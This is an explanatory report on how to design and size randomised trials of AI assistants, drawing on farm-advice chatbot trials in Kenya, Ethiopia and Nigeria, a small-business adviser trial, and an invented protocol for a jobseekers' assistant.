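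Advice also spreads, as it may have done between neighbours in the Gujarat trial. A programmer who has an AI assistant may pass a finished script to a colleague who doesn't, or give him twice as much code to review. In either case, comparing the two would give a wrong estimate of the assistant's effect. *Cluster randomisation* reduces this problem by randomly assigning whole groups, such as villages or clinics, instead of individuals. For an AI assistant, the group could be a school class, a team of programmers or a household that shares a phone.

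The group to randomise can be a trader and his customers rather than a place. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, a pilot in Kenya, randomises local traders who sell farm supplies and give advice. The chatbot helps coordinate each trader with the farmers he serves, so giving it to only some of his customers would make little sense.

### Registering the plan and protecting the answers

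A pre-analysis plan, which the Gujarat trial lacked, is just as useful in a trial of an AI assistant. The plan should state the main outcome, the planned comparisons, what counts as using the assistant, and either which version people will get or that the developer will keep updating it.

A public register also shows how a plan has changed. In April 2026, the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, published changes to the trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages. Of the 300 villages that get the app, 100 will have extra sessions to introduce more farmers to it. In another 100, farmers will meet to share their experiences and give feedback to Digital Green, the app's maker. After meeting the maker, these farmers may give more favourable answers in the next survey. The researchers can check for this by comparing their answers with those from the last 100 villages, which will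 have neither kind of session.

Interviewers should have no connection with the provider, and it helps if the researchers have none either. The lead researcher on the Kenyan trial works for the International Food Policy Research Institute, which has a long-standing partnership with Digital Green and is helping to refine FarmerChat (IFPRI, 2025). The researchers therefore know the app well, but their employer has an interest in its success.

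Some questions should be about things the assistant can't affect, as the questions about crop prices were in Gujarat. An evaluator of an office assistant could ask staff with and without a licence for it how long their commute takes. If those with a licence report shorter commutes, they may be giving favourable answers about everything.

A trial should also last long enough to include the conditions in which advice matters. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports that, in a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in India, the benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather. A trial in one mild season might have found almost no benefit. Similarly, a trial of a study assistant should cover a full course, including the final exam, and a trial of an accounting assistant should cover a full year, including the tax deadline.

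Researchers can collect early results while a study is still running. In *Digital Advisory Channels for Women Farmers in Malawi* (Bedi, Garikipati and Talevi, 2026), participants choose between fertiliser and sugar straight after an advice session, much as Kenyan farmers chose between lime and soap. The choice doesn't show whether a woman would choose the same item a month later.

### How many people a trial needs

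Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which means that if the assistant has an effect of a given size, 80% of such trials would detect it. With *n* people in each group and the effect *d* in standard deviations, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/*n*). An estimate passes the usual 5% test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to pass, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

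*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*²

Researchers who randomise whole villages instead of individuals need more people, because neighbours share soil, weather and shops, so each one adds less information than a stranger would. With *m* people per village and a correlation of *ρ* between neighbours' outcomes, the sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large. With 20 people per village and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large.

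| True effect (SD) | People per group, assigned individually | People per group, 20 per village | Villages per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 123 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 765 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,058 | 153 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 12,231 | 612 |

Interviewing more people in the same villages soon adds little information. AEA RCT Registry's *Adoption and Impacts of a Digital Information Technology* (2026) describes a Ugandan trial with 30 villages in three equal groups. With a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same village, the ten villages in each group can't provide more information than 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 unrelated people, however many farmers the researchers interview. At that limit, the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations but not a much smaller one.

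Low use also increases the number of people a trial needs. If an assistant improves its users' results by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 40% of the people offered it become users, the average effect is 0.08. The trial then needs 2,450 people per group instead of 392. Adjusting for people's earlier results reduces the required sample, by a quarter if their results before and after have a correlation of 0.5.

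Many trials of AI are far too small to detect modest effects. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can detect effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) compares the business plans of 36 students who practised with an AI tool and 16 who didn't. The first group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, which was barely significant at the 5% level. In a trial of that size, an estimate has to reach about 0.59 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, any significant result in the tool's favour would overstate it by a factor of about three or more.

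When no single trial can be large enough, researchers can pool several. Averaging four equally large trials, each with a standard error of 0.07, gives a standard error of 0.035. Farm advice has enough trials for this. J-PAL has reviewed 41 randomised evaluations of information for farmers. *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex opinion piece by researchers who tested a digital advice service, reports more than 15 randomised trials of such advice in eight countries and cites a pooled analysis that found higher yields overall.

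Pooling trial results is harder with AI assistants because the models change. A trial of GPT-4 in 2023 and a trial of a current model may both test "access to AI", but the average of their results describes neither model. Trials would be easier to combine if they shared an outcome and a comparison group and started at about the same time.

### Three trials of AI farm advice

Three large trials now under way use most of these methods. One is the Kenyan trial registered by Abate. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) is a second trial of FarmerChat, in Ethiopia, and *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is a trial of a different chatbot. None has published results yet.

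| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Northern Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 villages, 3,000 observations | 317 villages, about 2,600 households | 240 villages, 1,680 households |
| Comparison group | No help to install FarmerChat | No introduction to FarmerChat | A chatbot that gives advice without explaining risk |
| Dates | September 2025 to March 2027 (two seasons) | May 2026 to January 2028 | May 2026 to December 2027 |
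| Main outcomes | Use of extension, knowledge, farming practices, ability to make decisions | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, farming practices, productivity | Spending on fertiliser, trust, satisfaction, yield, profit margin |
| How researchers will measure yields | Not stated | Household surveys | Not stated |

The Kenyan trial also tests a motivational video, which half of the villages get, with or without FarmerChat. All 300 villages with the app can still be compared with the 300 without it. But productivity and income are only secondary outcomes, so the trial could succeed on all its main outcomes without showing that anyone harvested more.

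If the 3,000 observations are five farmers in each village, and neighbours' outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, the trial can detect an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations. That is roughly 7% of the average harvest if yields vary as much as they did in Gujarat. Adjusting for earlier harvests would let the trial detect smaller effects, but it could still easily miss a gain of 4%, the average in the review that Cole and Fernando cite.

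In Ethiopia, extension agents in two groups of villages are trained to use FarmerChat, and those in one group are also encouraged to introduce the app to farmers. Comparing the groups will show whether farmers benefit from using the app themselves or whether it is enough for their adviser to have it. The researchers expect to be able to detect a rise in farm revenue of 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the average. Few advice services have ever raised revenue that much, so finding no significant effect on revenue would be weak evidence against the app.

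The trial may also be less sensitive to changes in farming practices than its registration suggests. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, the trial can detect an effect of 0.17 standard deviations on chemical fertiliser use, or about 3.5 percentage points. But 45% of farmers already use fertiliser, and a yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so 0.17 standard deviations would be closer to 8.5 points.

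All four groups in the Nigerian trial get a chatbot, so the trial will not show whether AI advice is better than none. The control group's version recommends a fertiliser package and gives a single estimate of the return. The other three versions explain how much the return could vary with weather and prices, and two of them use a video or an investment game to help. This is a sensible design for a developer who has already decided to offer a chatbot. Chamberlin and colleagues will record satisfaction and yield as main outcomes, so they can check whether the version farmers like best also helps them most.

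### An average that hid gains and losses

The trial by Otis and colleagues is further along, and its results show how averages can mislead. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half received the AI adviser, and the other half received business guides from the International Labour Organization, which the researchers chose as a placebo because people rarely read such guides. Only one of the 640 entrepreneurs later mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

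The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97% completed every follow-up. On a combined score for revenue and profit, owners with the adviser averaged 0.05 standard deviations higher than the others, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.16. A single survey of the same owners, with no adjustment for earlier results, would have given an interval about 40% wider.

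The average combined two opposite results. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. Owners above the median may have gained over 15%, although that estimate is less certain. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, along with comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, which showed no difference.

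The owners reported their own revenue and profit, so they could have overstated the gains out of courtesy. But courtesy would not explain why struggling owners reported lower profits after receiving a free adviser.

Struggling and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they seem to have followed different suggestions. Struggling owners with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which can cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the results. Two months is also a short time to judge a price cut, since new customers may take longer to arrive.

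In many other studies, the weakest workers gained most from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) concludes that AI often narrows differences within groups of fairly similar workers, though this varies by setting and task. A customer service agent who follows a suggested reply takes little risk, because most suggestions for a narrow task are good. A business owner who consults an AI adviser gets ideas that range from excellent to ruinous, and has to choose among them herself.

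Praise for the adviser came mostly from the owners who gained. When asked an open question about changes to their business that didn't refer to AI, stronger owners with the adviser were 11 percentage points more likely to mention AI than stronger owners without it. Among struggling owners the difference was 2 points, which could be chance. A charity collecting such stories would have heard plenty from owners the adviser helped and almost nothing from those it harmed.

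Evaluators should therefore name in advance the groups that an assistant might harm. Testing whether effects differ between groups requires a larger trial. If researchers split their sample in half, the estimated difference in effect between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the halves takes 1,568 people per trial arm, compared with 392 for an overall effect of the same size.

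### When the assistant changes during the trial

Researchers who study agricultural extension can usually assume that the advice stays the same throughout a study, that the control group doesn't receive it, and that farmers know how to get it by phone. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed could not make any of the equivalent assumptions about AI.

One team was designing a study with a public model that could run code, but the model later began to refuse more requests and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches everyone with the assistant on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service rather than of one model. If the change reaches some participants before others, their results are no longer comparable.

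Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. This is right for questions about a particular model, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. For a farm-advice service, a fixed version could mean spending two years testing a product that farmers can no longer get. A ministry that will receive every update should test the service with its updates and record the date of each.

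People in control groups also use AI from other sources. In the Kenyan business trial, 38% of the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Otis and colleagues did not mention AI in their recruitment advertisement, partly so that people who didn't get the adviser would not look for another one. Other researchers lend participants laptops that block AI websites, or let them admit at the end, without penalty, that they used AI. Paying participants for good results makes a study more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI.

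Whether a trial should block the control group from using other AI depends on the decision it will inform. A school considering a ban on chatbots needs a comparison with students who don't have them. A ministry considering paying for its own chatbot needs to know whether that chatbot is better than the free ones people already use, so it should let the control group use those and ask both groups what they used. The difference between the groups will probably be smaller than if the control group had no chatbot, and the trial will need more people to detect it.

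People get better at using AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little at first but possibly a lot after six months of learning. Evaluators can ask about experience at the start and randomise novices and regular users separately, so that each arm of the trial has a similar mix of both. They can also give participants only the training that real users would get. Even so, a trial measures what people can do with an assistant now, and a developer may want to know what they will do with it in three years.

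### Testing routine releases

Developers have a strong case that full trials are too slow for routine decisions. The Kenyan trial will take 19 months. A team that released an update every two weeks would change its assistant about 40 times in that period, so the results would not describe a single version. The trial would also be far too small to judge any one update. An improvement of 0.01 standard deviations in users' results may be worth having, but detecting it takes 156,800 people per group. Researchers also can't rerun the trial for each new model, as they would a computer benchmark, because they would have to recruit new people each time.

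This argument is much weaker for the decision whether to offer an assistant at all. A government may make that decision once and keep to it for a decade, so 19 months is not long to wait, especially if the rollout takes that long anyway.

A developer can test an update by comparing the new version with the old one on a measure that its systems already record. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Cullivan and Chang, 2024) describes a randomised comparison of two workplace support bots, an old one that followed a flowchart and a new one that used GPT models. Both drew on the same documents. An escalation normally means that the user still needed other help, and fewer of the new bot's conversations ended in one. Escalations can also fall because people give up or believe a wrong answer, so a developer should have experts check a random sample of conversations from both versions.

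Testing each version only against the last one can miss a gradual decline. If every update makes users' results worse by 0.005 standard deviations, no test will detect the change, but after 40 updates the results will be 0.2 standard deviations worse. To measure the total effect, the developer can keep a small random group of users on an old version, or without the assistant, for a year or so and compare them with everyone else. The developer still needs to fix security faults and dangerous advice in the old version, but the other changes can wait.

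### A protocol for a jobseekers' assistant

Suppose a national employment service has an assistant that finds vacancies and helps people write applications and practise interviews. A few offices already use it, and 80% of users there say it helped them. Another 400 offices are waiting for it. All the figures in this example are invented. The service wants to know whether the assistant raises people's earnings, and it could proceed as follows.

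1. **Question.** Does offering the assistant, with its normal updates, raise earnings in the year after someone registers as unemployed, compared with the help and the free chatbots that jobseekers use now?
2. **Assignment.** A computer picks 200 of the 400 offices to start now. The service assigns whole offices because jobseekers swap advice and staff will use the assistant too. The other offices start 15 months later.
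3. **People.** The trial covers everyone who registers in the first three months, about 250 people per office. They all stay in the analysis, whether or not they ever open the assistant.
4. **Main outcome.** Earnings come from the tax register, which also covers people who ignore surveys. It misses undeclared work.
5. **Subgroups.** The service registers one comparison in advance, between people who earned more and less than the median in the year before they lost their jobs.
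6. **Survey.** After six months, the national statistics office interviews 1,500 random people from each group. It asks what AI they have used, how they are feeling, and whether anyone has helped them with childcare costs, which the assistant doesn't cover. It also asks users how much the assistant has added to their earnings.
7. **Updates.** Each update reaches all 200 offices on the same day, and the service keeps a record of what changed.

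Each group has 50,000 people. Average earnings and their standard deviation are both $12,000, and the correlation in earnings between people at the same office is 0.005. Each group is therefore equivalent to 50,000 ÷ (1 + 249 × 0.005), or about 22,300 unrelated people, which is enough to detect a gain of about $320, or 2.7%. Interviewing 100,000 people would be unaffordable, but looking them up in a register costs little.

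The service also registers how it will use the result. The assistant costs $100 for each person offered it, including staff time. If the whole confidence interval for the gain in earnings is above $100, the other offices get the assistant as planned. If the whole interval is below $100, the service withdraws it. Otherwise the 200 offices keep waiting while the trial enrols new jobseekers for another three months. The interval will extend about $220 either side of the estimate, so an estimated gain of $400 would be enough to go ahead, but $200 would mean extending the trial.

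A jobseeker whose application the assistant improved may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone at a waiting office. The assistant would then appear to raise earnings even if it created no extra employment. To check this, the service can start the assistant in a quarter of the offices in some regions and three quarters in others, choosing the regions at random. If people at waiting offices do worse in regions where more offices have the assistant, some of its apparent benefit comes from users taking jobs those people would have got.

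The survey lets the service compare reported benefit with the measured outcome. Suppose the trial finds an average gain of $400 among people offered the assistant, and half of them used it. The average gain per user is then $800, provided the offer made no difference to the rest. If users reported that the assistant had added $1,600 on average, they overstated its benefit by a factor of two. The service could use that ratio to interpret next year's user survey, which is much cheaper than another trial, but it should measure the ratio again if the developer starts training the assistant on users' ratings.
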